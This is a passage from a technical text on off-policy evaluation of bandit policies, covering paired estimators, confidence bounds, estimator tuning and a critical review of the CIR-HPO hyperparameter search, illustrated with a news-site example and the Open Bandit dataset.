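D(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) rᵢ

In the five-round log, the terms are −0.5, 0, 0.8, 0 and 2.0, so D is 0.46. Estimating the two values separately gives the same D, 1.06 − 0.60, but a different standard error.

Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, start from the fact that the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Both estimates use the same clicks, so the covariance is positive, and engineers who treat them as independent overstate the noise. With clicks, r² equals r, and the variance follows from expanding the square:

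E[(w − 1)² r] = E[w² r] − 2V(π) + V(π0)

Var(D) = ( E[w² r] − 2V(π) + V(π0) − (V(π) − V(π0))² ) / n

For the near candidate, the first line is 0.070 − 0.106 + 0.050 = 0.014, which makes the standard error about 0.00084. If the estimate equals the true improvement of 0.003, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is 0.003 − 1.645 × 0.00084, or about 0.0016. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a standard error of 0.0024 and a lower bound of about −0.0009, so the same policy fails only because the engineers calculated the standard error differently.

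Pairing helps most when the candidate stays close to π0. A round with a weight of 1 contributes zero to D, whether or not the reader clicked. In the running example, the near candidate's weighted rewards have a correlation of 0.89 with the plain rewards, compared with only 0.40 for a far candidate. Pairing therefore cuts the near candidate's standard error by almost two thirds, but it cuts the far candidate's only from 0.0038 to 0.0032.

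The improvement over the baseline can be easier to estimate than the candidate's value. According to Jeunen and Ustimenko, this happens when the variance of the baseline's estimate is less than twice its covariance with the candidate's estimate. For clicks logged by π0, the condition reduces to V(π) > V(π0)/2, which any candidate worth considering will meet.

Pairing affects the ranking of the candidates only once their scores include a margin.

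The policy in production is sometimes not the one that produced the log. Jeunen and Ustimenko note that companies often add extra randomness to the production policy to collect more useful data. In that case, the paired term is the candidate's probability minus the production policy's, divided by the propensity and multiplied by the reward.

They also subtract a constant β from the reward, giving terms (w − 1)(r − β). Since w − 1 averages zero under full support, any constant fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is lowest at

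β* = E[(w − 1)² r] / E[(w − 1)²]

The best constant, β*, is an average click rate that gives more weight to rounds where the two policies disagree. For clicks, using it reduces E[(w − 1)² r] by exactly the fraction β*. If β* is near the site's click rate of 0.05, the standard error falls by only about 2.5 per cent. The correction is more useful when rewards are usually close to 1.

To test the paired estimators, Jeunen and Ustimenko simulated logs of between 800 and 1.6 million rounds with 5, 10 or 15 actions. They compared two trained policies, one built on logistic regression and one on a random forest, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The paired estimators detected the difference more often than separate confidence intervals, and the version with β did best. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of pairing, because requiring two intervals not to overlap is stricter than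 a test that treats the estimates as independent. In a second simulation, with continuous actions and a true difference of 0.005, the separate intervals never detected the difference.

In two-week A/B tests on a short-video platform, a policy trained to maximise a lower bound on its own value raised the target metric by 0.04 to 0.27 per cent, and one trained on the paired bound raised it by 0.14 to 0.32 per cent. These 95 per cent intervals come from separate tests and overlap, so they don't show that pairing produced the better policy.

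### Hoeffding, Bernstein and Student's t

Let X be the term that one round contributes to the estimate, which is wr for the value and (w − 1)r for the improvement. Let b be the width of the interval in which X must lie, and let s² be the sample variance of X. Each bound below is the average of X minus a margin.

| Bound | Margin | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) | Independent rounds and a known b |
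| Empirical Bernstein | √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) | Independent rounds and a known b |
| Student's t | t √( s² / n ) | Independent rounds and an approximately normal average |

In the last row, t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.645 for the news site. The first two bounds have finite-sample guarantees, while the t bound generally has only an asymptotic one.

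With δ = 0.05, the margins for the news site are as follows.

| | Near candidate's value | Far candidate's value | Near candidate's improvement | Far candidate's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.026 | 0.87 | 0.026 | 0.87 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0063 | 0.053 | 0.0036 | 0.052 |
| Student's t | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 0.0014 | 0.0053 |

Hoeffding's margin depends only on the largest possible weight, so pairing doesn't reduce it. The near candidate's terms run from 0 to 3 before pairing and from −1 to 2 after it, a width of 3 in both cases. The Bernstein margin uses the observed variance but still includes a term for the largest possible weight. For a far candidate's value, this term accounts for 0.043 of the 0.053 margin, even if no click with a weight of 100 appears in the log.

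The near candidate's true improvement is 0.003, so it passes with the t bound and narrowly fails with the Bernstein bound. If the estimate equals the true improvement, the t bound becomes positive at about 4,200 rounds, the Bernstein bound at about 26,000, and the Hoeffding bound at about 1.5 million.

Saito and Nomura tested the three bounds in their simulated environment. They trained one policy, fixed its temperature at β = 10, and bounded its value using validation logs of 400 to 12,800 rounds, collected by logging policies with β0 = 0, 3 and 20. The Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds never exceeded the true value, although δ = 0.05 permits this in up to 5% of logs. The t bound exceeded it at about that rate and was the tightest throughout. At β0 = 20, the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds were too loose to appear on the plot.

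Their Hoeffding margin, as printed, is w_max √(2 ln(2/δ)/n), where w_max is the largest possible weight. This is about 2.2 times the one-sided textbook margin in the table, so the comparison overstates how wide a Hoeffding margin has to be, although the textbook version would still be far too wide for a click rate. More importantly, they tested a policy chosen without the validation rounds. An error rate near 5 per cent for one such policy does not carry over to the winner among many, which needs simultaneous bounds.

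### When the t bound goes wrong

The t bound assumes that the average is roughly normal. Saito and Nomura warn that weighted rewards often have a heavy upper tail, which can make this a poor assumption in a small log. With such a tail, both the estimate and its standard error are too low on most small logs and too high on a few, so the real error rate can be far from δ.

An upper tail usually makes a lower bound on the value too cautious, because a click that inflates the estimate also inflates the standard error. For the candidate that always shows a headline with a propensity of 0.01, a single click in 50 rounds gives a score of 2 with a standard error of 2, so the t bound is about −1.4. This bound is correct but useless, since the candidate's true value is 0.3.

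The unsafe errors come from rare terms that are large and negative. Suppose again that π0 takes an action worth 0.1 in 99 per cent of rounds and one worth 1 in the rest, while the candidate always takes the common action. The true improvement is −0.009. In the 61 per cent of 50-round logs that lack the rare action, every paired term is about 0.001, the sample variance is zero, and the t lower bound on the improvement is 0.001. The t bound is therefore wrong in at least 61 per cent of logs, though it should be wrong in at most 5 per cent. In the logs without the rare action, the Bernstein margin is 0.18 because it allows for terms missing from the log. This puts the lower bound below zero, so the candidate fails.

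The doubly robust estimator needs extra care for the same reason. Round 2 of the five-round log has a large weight and no click. If a log happens to contain no rounds like it, the estimate is too high and its standard error is too small.

*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) tested another asymptotic method, a bound based on empirical likelihood, on 100 simulated logs of 10,000 rounds. The bound lay very close to the true value on average, but for small δ it exceeded the true value more often than allowed. By a common measure, the weights in this test left a log with only as much information as 655 rounds collected by the candidate itself, so a log of 10,000 rounds is not always a large one.

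### Clipping and the Efron-Stein bound

Instead of subtracting a wide margin from IPS, engineers can use an estimator that rarely overestimates in the first place. The simplest is the clipped estimator that Strehl and colleagues analyse, with weights

w_τ = π(a|x) / max(π0(a|x), τ)

If the propensities are correct, the average shortfall in a context is the sum of π(a|x) μ(x, a) (1 − π0(a|x)/τ) over the actions with a propensity below τ.

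Clipping also narrows the margin, because no weight can exceed 1/τ. With τ = 0.1, the part of a far candidate's Bernstein margin that depends on the largest weight falls from 0.043 to 0.0043. But clipping also removes some of the candidate's estimated value, so it raises the lower bound only if the margin shrinks by more than the estimate does. The paired estimate should clip only the candidate's weight, because clipping the logging policy's weight of 1 as well would lower the estimate of V(π0) and could make the improvement look larger than it is.

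The protection against overestimation depends on accurate propensities. Strehl and colleagues give an example in which every reward is 1 and the candidate always takes one action, whose true propensity is τ + ε but whose estimated propensity is τ. The expected estimate is then (τ + ε)/τ. With τ = 0.01 and a true propensity of 0.015, the candidate appears to be worth 1.5 instead of 1.

Kuzborskij and colleagues start from the self-normalised estimate and bound its error with an Efron-Stein inequality, which measures how much the estimate would change if one round were drawn again. Their bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 2:

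V(π) ≥ B · (SNIPS(π) − ε)₊ − √( x / (2n) )

ε = √( 2(V* + U*) (x + ½ ln(1 + V*/U*)) )

The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. V* adds up the squared influence of each round's weight on the estimate, with some of the weights redrawn, and U* is the average of V* given the contexts. The factor B, which is at most 1, corrects for the bias of self-normalisation. The last term accounts for the random draw of contexts.

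Engineers compute V*, U* and B by keeping the logged contexts, drawing new actions from π0 many times, and averaging over the resulting weights. This requires the full logging policy, not just the propensities of the logged actions. The weights don't need to be capped.

The theorem assumes that exactly one action in each context earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. This fits classification, where one label is correct, but not headlines, since a reader may click on either or neither. The formula also gives too large an ε for a low click rate. Even for a candidate identical to π0, with every weight equal to 1, ε is 0.057 at 20,000 rounds and 95 per cent confidence. That exceeds the site's click rate, so the lower bound is zero at best.

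The Efron-Stein bound works much better when rewards are close to 1. In Kuzborskij and colleagues' synthetic test, with three candidates and ten trials, selecting by the bound returned the best policy in every trial with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 rounds. Selecting by the doubly robust estimate earned average rewards of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.95, against 1.00 for the best policy. On eight real classification datasets, selecting by the bound earned average rewards of 0.90 or 0.91, while selecting by the doubly robust estimate earned between 0.21 and 0.91. For two of the datasets, Kuzborskij and colleagues had to relax δ from 0.01 to 0.05 because no bound was informative at 0.01.

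### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, compress large weighted rewards with a logarithm:

LS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/λ) ln(1 + λ wᵢ rᵢ)

As λ approaches 0 this becomes IPS. A larger λ compresses more. With λ = 1/√n, which is 0.0071 for the news site, a click with a weight of 3 counts as 2.97 and one with a weight of 100 counts as 76. For non-negative rewards and a λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

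V(π) ≥ LS(π) − ln(1/δ) / (λn)

The proof uses the ratio (1 + λwr)/(1 + λV(π)), which is never negative and averages 1 because the average of 1 + λwr is 1 + λV(π). The product of these ratios over n independent rounds also averages 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 + λV(π)) ≤ λV(π) gives the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the largest possible weight, which is a big advantage over the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds.

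Smoothing lowers the estimate by at most (λ/2) E[w²r²] on average, so a larger λ raises this limit but reduces the second part of the margin. The best compromise is λ = √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n E[w²r²]) ), which gives a total margin of at most √( 2 E[w²r²] ln(1/δ) / n ) on average. For the news site, this bound is 0.0046 for the near candidate and 0.0086 for a far one, compared with Bernstein margins of 0.0063 and 0.053.

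Sakhi and colleagues' theorem requires non-negative rewards, which rules out the paired terms and the doubly robust estimator. But for clicks, the same proof works for the paired terms. They are never below −1, so 1 + λ(w − 1)r stays positive for any λ below 1, and the product still averages 1. With λ at about 0.15, the near candidate's margin is roughly 0.0020 and its lower bound roughly 0.001, so it passes with a guarantee that holds for a log of any size, which the Bernstein bound could not provide on the same 20,000 rounds.

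The original guarantee for learning a policy has a related weakness, because its variance term does not vanish even when π0 is already optimal. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) identifies this problem and adjusts the objective to fix it. With paired terms, a candidate identical to π0 has zero variance.

In their evaluation and selection experiments, Sakhi and colleagues set λ = 1/√n. This is reasonable when rewards are often 1, as in their classification data, but a poor default for the news site. There, the second part of the margin alone would be 0.021, and the smoothing would hardly change the ranking, since it would lower the near candidate's score by about 0.0002 on average and a far candidate's by at most 0.0009.

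The first comparison measured how tight the bounds were. With 256 rounds from the largest dataset, the gap between the bound and the true value was 36 per cent of the true value for logarithmic smoothing, 92 per cent for empirical Bernstein with clipping and 100 per cent for Efron-Stein. With 16,384 rounds, the gaps fell to 3.5, 14 and 26 per cent, respectively.

The selection experiment used 11 datasets with 10 random seeds each. The four candidates were a deliberately flawed logging policy, a near-ideal policy and two policies trained on the log. The table totals the results over all 110 runs. Implicit exploration, in the fifth row, adds a constant to every propensity.

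| Score used for selection | Worse than π0 | Better than π0, but not the best | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 11 | 24 | 75 |
| Self-normalised IPS | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| Efron-Stein bound | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| Empirical Bernstein with clipping | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Implicit exploration bound | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Logarithmic smoothing bound | 0 | 24 | 86 |

All 11 of IPS's unsafe choices were on datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples. Logarithmic smoothing made no unsafe choices and found the best policy as often as the self-normalised estimate did. The table's middle column probably includes runs that kept π0, since π0 was a candidate and has no column of its own. That would explain why the Efron-Stein bound, which did well in Kuzborskij and colleagues' tests, never found the best policy here. Sakhi and colleagues also added noise to the rewards, which violates the bound's assumption that only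 one action is rewarded.

These results are encouraging, but choosing among four policies, one of them near-ideal, is much easier than searching through hundreds of similar settings. Sakhi and colleagues' theory gives a better reason to expect the method to scale. With m candidates, the policy with the highest LS score falls short of the best candidate by at most

λ E[ (wr)² / (1 + λwr) ] + 2 ln(2m/δ) / (λn)

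with probability at least 1 − δ, where w is the best candidate's weight. The weights of the bad candidates don't matter, however large they are. For the news site's 101 candidates, the best λ makes this limit about 0.015. The near candidate is only 0.008 better than a far one, so the guarantee does not yet rule out a bad choice.

### Tuning the estimator

The clipping threshold τ, the smoothing parameter λ, and the settings of the doubly robust estimator's reward model are also hyperparameters. In supervised learning, engineers would choose such settings by cross-validation. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) argues that cross-validation is impossible here, because measuring an estimator's error requires the policy's true value, which the estimator is supposed to find.

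Its alternative, SLOPE, compares the estimates with each other. For clipping, engineers start with the smallest τ, which has the least bias and the most variance, and compute a confidence interval for each setting as τ rises. They stop when an interval fails to overlap at least one earlier interval, and keep the setting before it. The lack of overlap suggests that bias has become larger than the noise. The method needs settings that can be ordered so that bias rises as variance falls. *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) notes that this monotonicity is an assumption. It is natural for a threshold, but it is unclear whether it holds for a choice between different kinds of estimator.

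Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2024), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that cross-validation can work after all. An unbiased estimate from held-out rounds can stand in for the true value, just as noisy labels do in supervised learning. For one fixed policy, their procedure is:

1. Choose an unbiased estimator, IPS or doubly robust, as the validator.
2. Split the log at random into two parts, with sizes in proportion to the variances of the estimator under test and the validator.
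3. Apply the estimator to one part and the validator to the other, and record the squared difference.
4. Repeat this for several splits (ten in their experiments), average the squared differences and add their standard deviation.
5. Choose the estimator with the lowest total, and apply it to the whole log.

The validator may be very noisy, but its noise is independent of the estimator's error, so it mostly adds the same amount to every estimator's measured error. A biased validator is more harmful because estimators with a similar bias score better against it. Using more splits reduces the randomness from splitting but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative log.

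Cief and colleagues tuned seven estimators under 90 conditions, which combined nine datasets, two target policies and five logging policies. Settings recommended by theory generally did best where they existed, so an engineer with a good theoretical value for τ or λ can use it and skip the tuning. Cross-validation often matched these settings and usually beat both SLOPE and the policy-adaptive method. When the methods had to choose both the estimator and its settings, cross-validation's mean squared error was about a tenth of the policy-adaptive method's.

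All of this concerns the value of a single fixed policy. Cief and colleagues leave policy learning to future work, because the settings would then have to suit every policy the search might propose. Minimizing squared error is also a different goal from tightening a lower bound, and an estimator that is accurate on average may still overestimate the candidates that matter.

Tuning the estimator on the same rounds that rank the candidates makes the optimistic bias worse. If the site tries 30 thresholds for each of its 101 candidates, it has 3,030 scores to choose from. Choosing the threshold with the highest score is worse still, because with non-negative rewards, raising τ can only lower the clipped estimate and raising λ can only lower the smoothed one. The highest score therefore always comes from the smallest τ or λ tried, which gives the least protection.

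It is safer to fix the estimator before scoring any candidate on the validation rounds. The reward model can come from the training rounds or from cross-fitting, in which engineers divide the rounds into, say, three parts and score each part with a model fitted on the other two. For logarithmic smoothing, they can estimate E[w²r²], or E[(w − 1)²r²] for the paired terms, on the training rounds and compute λ from it. Overfitting may distort this estimate, but the bound still holds with a wrong λ, and only the margin widens. If λ is twice or half its best value, the margin grows by about a quarter. For the near candidate's improvement, that makes the margin 0.0026, and the candidate still passes.

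If engineers choose λ on the validation rounds, the bound has to account for that choice. In their learning experiments, Sakhi and colleagues do this for 100 possible values of λ by making the bound hold for all of them at once, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ). For the near candidate, this raises the margin on the improvement from 0.0020 to about 0.0033, and the policy fails again.

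## Searching with a conservative score and a pull towards the logging policy

If a search ranks candidates by lower confidence bounds instead of plain estimates, a candidate with a noisy score needs a higher estimate to win. Saito and Nomura rank candidates this way and also mix each one with the logging policy before scoring it. They call the method conservative and imitation-regularised hyperparameter optimisation (CIR-HPO). It takes a few more lines of code than the usual procedure and, by their account, no more computing time.

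### The procedure

CIR-HPO repeats these steps for T trials.

1. Let a search method propose a hyperparameter setting θ, given the earlier settings and their scores.
2. Train a candidate with this setting on the training rounds.
3. Compare the candidate with π0 in a paired t-test on the validation rounds. Record s = 1 if π0 is significantly better, s = −1 if it is significantly worse, and s = 0 otherwise.
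4. Update the share α from all the test results so far.
5. Mix the candidate with π0, so that the new policy follows π0 with probability α and the candidate with probability 1 − α.
6. Compute the t lower bound on the mixture's value. If it is at least as high as the current best policy's bound, the mixture becomes the current best.
7. Store the setting and its bound, and start the next trial.

With the default δ = 0.1 and 1,000 validation rounds, the score in step 6 is the IPS estimate minus 1.28 standard errors, and the test in step 3 requires a difference of at least 1.65 standard errors in either direction.

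The usual procedure starts with π0 as its current best policy. Saito and Nomura's listing of CIR-HPO omits this step, so the search can return π0 only if α reaches 1, but the step is easy to restore. The listing also outputs the best setting θ, although the policy that scored best is a mixture that depends on α. Engineers therefore have to store α along with θ, because they lose the protection if they retrain with θ and deploy the result unmixed.

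### How α moves

The share of π0 after t trials is

α_t = α_init + (1 − α_init) · (t/T)^γ · (s₁ + … + s_t)/t

The last factor is the average test result so far, which is 1 if π0 has won every test and −1 if it has lost every test. The exponent γ sets how soon the results start to count. The table shows a run of five trials with α_init = 0.5.

| Trial | Test result | s | Average so far | α with γ = 0.01 | α with γ = 1 |
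|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | π0 better | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | No clear difference | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | π0 better | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 4 | π0 worse | −1 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 5 | π0 better | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both columns end at 0.70 because (t/T)^γ is 1 at the last trial for any γ. With the default γ = 0.01, the schedule has almost no effect. Even in a search of 1,000 trials, the factor is 0.93 at the first trial, so a single significant result moves α from 0.5 to 0.97 or 0.03.

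The formula does not do quite what the paper says it does. Saito and Nomura write that α ends at 0 if π0 is significantly worse than every candidate. In that case the average is −1, and the formula gives

α_T = α_init − (1 − α_init) = 2α_init − 1

This is 0 only if α_init is one half. If α starts at 0.8, it ends at 0.6, and the returned policy still follows a bad logging policy most of the time. If α starts at 0.2, it ends at −0.6, and the mixture becomes 1.6 times the candidate minus 0.6 times π0, which can give some actions a negative probability. The paper lists defaults for δ and γ but not for α_init, where one half is the obvious choice. To use a different starting value, engineers can replace the factor 1 − α_init with α_init whenever the average is negative, which keeps α between 0 and 1.

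When no test is significant, α stays at its starting value. If the log is short and α starts at one half, the site then gives up half of any improvement it has found.

### What mixing does to a policy

Let π be a candidate, w its importance weight and π_α its mixture with π0. The logging policy's own weight is always 1, so the mixture's weight is (1 − α)w + α. Subtracting 1 gives

w_α − 1 = (1 − α)(w − 1)

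and therefore, for the paired estimate D of the improvement over π0,

D(π_α) = (1 − α) D(π)

The same factor applies to the true improvement and to the standard error of D. For the news site, this gives the following values.

| α | Near candidate's true improvement | Each far candidate's true improvement | Far candidate's largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0030 | −0.0050 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.0015 | −0.0025 | 50.5 |
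| 0.8 | 0.0006 | −0.0010 | 20.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mixing a far candidate with π0 makes it less harmful, but the mixture is still worse than π0 for any α below 1. The safety guarantee counts even a small loss as a failure, so selecting the far candidate is unsafe at α = 0.8, just as it is at α = 0.

Mixing also can't help a candidate pass a paired test. The estimated improvement and its standard error shrink by the same factor, so the t-statistic doesn't change. The lower bound on the improvement shrinks by that factor too, so a negative bound stays negative until α reaches 1, where it is zero.

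Saito and Nomura's formula for s is ambiguous because it compares π0 with the mixture, which depends on α, and α depends on s. The algebra above shows that the t-statistic is the same before and after mixing, so engineers can test the unmixed candidate, as in step 3.

Mixing is more useful if the site can accept a small loss. Suppose it tolerates a proportional loss of 2 per cent, or 0.001 at a click rate of 0.050. A far candidate loses 0.005, so the mixture stays within this limit when α is at least 0.8. The site doesn't know the true loss, but it can use the lower bound on the improvement instead. If the bound is −0.010, an α of 0.9 limits the loss to 0.001 at the bound's confidence level.

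A mixture can also be seen as a cautious way to collect evidence about a candidate policy, rather than as a finished improvement. Following the candidate on a random 20 per cent of visits and π0 on the rest amounts to an A/B test. If the site records which policy served each visit, it can estimate the candidate's value directly, without importance weights.

### What the two changes do for the news site

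The table compares plain IPS scores with conservative ones at δ = 0.1, again assuming normal and independent errors in the candidates' IPS scores.

| Score used for ranking | Chance that a far candidate beats the near one, 100 far candidates | The same with 1,000 far candidates |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 62% | 94% |
| Lower bound on the value, no mixing | 28% | 71% |
| Lower bound on the value, α = 0.5 for all | 39% | 82% |
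| Lower bound on the improvement, any common α | 17% | 55% |

The conservative score more than halves the risk with a hundred far candidates, because it subtracts 0.0045 from a far candidate's estimate and only 0.0023 from the near candidate's. It reduces the risk much less with a thousand far candidates. Their highest lower bound averages 0.0519, which is above π0's true value of 0.050, although each candidate's true value is only 0.045.

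Mixing partly undoes the benefit of the conservative score. Moving the candidates towards π0 makes their standard errors more alike, so the score favours the near one less. The far candidate wins more often at α = 0.5 than without mixing, but when it does, the site loses only half as much.

Ranking by the lower bound on the improvement avoids this side effect, because multiplying every bound by the common factor 1 − α does not change their order. CIR-HPO already computes the paired estimate for its t-test, so the change requires no extra computation. π0 gets a score of exactly zero, so a search that starts from π0 would accept only candidates with a positive lower bound. Saito and Nomura did not test this variant.

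For a far candidate, the true loss of 0.005 is about 1.55 standard errors of the paired difference, so the test detects it in only 46 per cent of logs. The near candidate beats π0 significantly in 97 per cent of logs. Over the 101 trials, the average result is about 0.45, and α ends near 0.72. The site would then lose 0.0014 instead of 0.005 with a far candidate, and gain 0.0008 instead of 0.003 with the near candidate.

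The near candidate loses most of its gain because α depends on how the typical setting compares with π0, whereas the engineers want to know how the best setting compares. If they widened the search space to include more bad settings, α would rise and the near candidate's mixture would get worse. The protection can also fail when most candidates beat π0, because α then falls and a bad candidate with a lucky score enters the ranking almost unmixed.

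The order of the trials also matters. The search compares mixtures made with different values of α, so the same setting can score differently early and late. An adaptive search method learns from these scores as if they were comparable.

The tally is probably biased towards π0, because the skewness of IPS can make a policy that favours rare actions look significantly worse than π0 when it is better. This makes the search more cautious, which helps when π0 is good but misses improvements when π0 is poor.

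### Results in the simulated environment

Saito and Nomura compared CIR-HPO with the usual procedure in the simulation they had used to demonstrate the failure, with 25 random seeds for each logging policy. The temperature β0 again controls how good the logging policy is.

| β0 | Usual procedure | CIR-HPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Much better than π0 | Much better than π0, but slower to get there |
| 3 | Slightly better than π0 on average | Slightly better on average, with less variation between runs |
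| 20 | Substantially worse than π0 | Not significantly worse than π0 |

The search progresses slowly at β0 = 0 because it is pulled towards π0, which chooses at random. The search starts without that information, so it mixes in a poor policy until enough tests have gone against it. At β0 = 3 the averages are similar, but the usual procedure is much more likely to end with a policy worse than π0.

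The share α responded as intended, with a stronger pull towards π0 when π0 was better. Saito and Nomura tracked α at five temperatures, from β0 = −3, where π0 is worse than random choice and has a value of 0.412, to β0 = 20, where it is nearly optimal. This is the most persuasive result in the paper, because no fixed α would suit both ends of that range.

CIR-HPO's own settings had little effect. Three values of δ gave no significant difference in the true value of the chosen policy, and the choice of γ made no significant difference at β0 = 0. At β0 = 20, a smaller γ led to faster convergence, but all values of γ reached the same level in the end, as expected from a factor that equals 1 at the last trial.

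An ablation at β0 = 20 removed one change at a time. The conservative score improved the final true value by 1.6 per cent and mixing improved it by 23.6 per cent. If the full method ended at about π0's value of 0.719, and the percentages are relative to the reduced versions, the search without mixing ended at about 0.58, almost a fifth below π0. That search still ranked its candidates by lower bounds, so the conservative score alone did not keep the result from falling below π0. The likely reasons are the very large weights at this temperature, the small validation set and the choice among 1,000 trials.

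The 23.6 per cent figure needs careful interpretation, though, because π0 is nearly optimal at this temperature and anything that keeps the search close to it will look good. Refusing to deploy any new policy would have given practically the same result. The ablation was run only where mixing can help most, and there is no matching figure for β0 = 0, where mixing slows the search.

The paper also doesn't compare CIR-HPO with simpler safeguards that an engineer would consider, such as a fixed α, or an ordinary search followed by a t-test of the winner on untouched rounds. Adding either to the simulation would take an afternoon. The paper tests CIR-HPO only against the usual procedure, on the grounds that nobody had proposed another method for tuning hyperparameters on logged bandit data.

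The results give average values with confidence intervals, but they also omit the share of runs that ended below π0, which is the quantity that a safety guarantee limits. Even if all 25 runs at one temperature had been safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### The test on data from a fashion shop

Saito and Nomura also tried CIR-HPO on real clicks from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest fashion e-commerce platform. Saito, Aihara and colleagues (2021) published these logs from a seven-day experiment in November 2019 in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. For each impression, the platform chose at random between a policy that picked items uniformly at random and one that used Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that shows an item more often the more likely it is to be the best.

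This design suits the problem because one log can be used for tuning and the other for checking. Saito and Nomura drew 100,000 rounds from the "Men's" campaign, treated Thompson sampling as the logging policy and tuned candidates on its log. They then estimated the value of the chosen policies on the random policy's log and averaged the results over five runs. With IPS as the estimator in the search, CIR-HPO's policies had an estimated value of 5.214 clicks per thousand rounds, compared with 5.199 for the usual procedure. With the doubly robust estimator, CIR-HPO reached 5.303 and was again ahead.

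The IPS gap is 0.015 clicks per thousand rounds, or 0.3 per cent, which is one and a half clicks in 100,000 rounds. The paper gives no standard error for it. The random policy's own click rate in the Men's campaign has a standard error of about 0.1 per thousand, seven times the gap, even though it is an unweighted average over more than 450,000 rounds. Weighting adds more noise: when a benchmark in the appendix of *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* used 300,000 rounds of the random log to estimate the value of Thompson sampling, the typical error of IPS was 1.3 per thousand. Some of this noise cancels when two policies share the same test rounds, but five runs with a gap this small are not enough to establish that CIR-HPO is better.

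More importantly, the comparison doesn't test safety, because the table of results has no value for π0. The dataset paper by Saito and colleagues reports the click rates of both logging policies, but its description of the data conflicts with Saito and Nomura's. Saito and Nomura state that the Men's data have 240 actions. According to the dataset paper, that campaign has 34 items and three positions, which makes 102 actions at most. The "ALL" campaign has 80 items, and 80 × 3 is 240. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, had already used 100,000 rounds of the ALL campaign and described them in almost the same words, with that calculation in the appendix. Saito and Nomura therefore probably got either the campaign's name or the number of actions wrong.

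The answer would change the meaning of the result.

| Campaign | Random policy, clicks per thousand | Thompson sampling (π0), clicks per thousand | Policy tuned by CIR-HPO with IPS (5.214) compared with π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 5.1 | 6.7 | 22% worse |
| ALL | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4% better |

If the data came from the Men's campaign, both procedures chose policies that were barely better than random and well below the logging policy π0, so CIR-HPO would have failed at what it was designed to do. If the data came from the ALL campaign, both procedures probably improved on π0 slightly. We cannot tell from the published numbers which campaign was used, and with IPS errors as large as those in the benchmark, neither comparison is precise.

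### What the method does not guarantee

No theorem bounds the probability that CIR-HPO returns a policy worse than π0. Saito and Nomura's propositions explain why the usual search fails, but they don't cover the corrected search. The δ in the algorithm does not provide a safety guarantee, although it resembles the δ used in such guarantees.

The lower bound in step 6 is valid only for a single policy fixed in advance. With δ = 0.1, about 100 of 1,000 such bounds will exceed the true values of their policies, and the search returns the policy with the highest bound. The mixture is also not fixed in advance, even in the first trial, because α depends on the validation rounds. A paired bound would remove the problem with α. If the bound on a candidate's improvement holds, multiplying both sides by 1 − α gives a valid bound for every mixture of that candidate with π0. Choosing the maximum over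 the trials would still need separate treatment.

The pull towards π0 is also the same in every context. On the news site, the log may support a candidate well on phones and hardly at all on desktops, but α mixes it with π0 in the same proportion on both. Falling back to π0 only in the contexts where the candidate has little support requires a different method.

As of December 2026, CIR-HPO appears to have no independent replication or direct successor, so the evidence for it is still one simulated environment and one inconclusive test on real data. Recent work addresses related problems. Cief and colleagues tune the estimator for a fixed policy, and *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does the same for reinforcement learning, where decisions affect later states. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) offers guarantees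 for choosing from a finite set of policies with a score that itself needs no tuning.

*Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) argues that, with many actions, training on an objective that is easy to optimise can produce better policies than training on a more accurate estimator of value, and can be less sensitive to hyperparameters. If that holds for a given system, engineers can try fewer settings, which makes them less likely to select a policy whose score is high by chance. They would still need a way to choose among the remaining policies, because the paper doesn't use its training objective for selection.

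## Departing from the logging policy only where the log supports it

A new policy can depart from π0 in some contexts and follow it in the others. This can raise its chance of passing a safety test, because contexts or actions with little data often cause most of the noise in the estimated improvement but contribute little to the improvement itself. Mixing the new policy with a constant share of π0 cannot raise that chance.

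### A candidate that changes only the phone visits

Suppose half of the news site's visits come from phones and half from desktops, and an article has two headlines. On desktops, π0 almost always shows headline A.

| Context | Headline | Click rate | π0's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phone | A | 0.056 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| phone | B | 0.044 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
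| desktop | A | 0.050 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| desktop | B | 0.052 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

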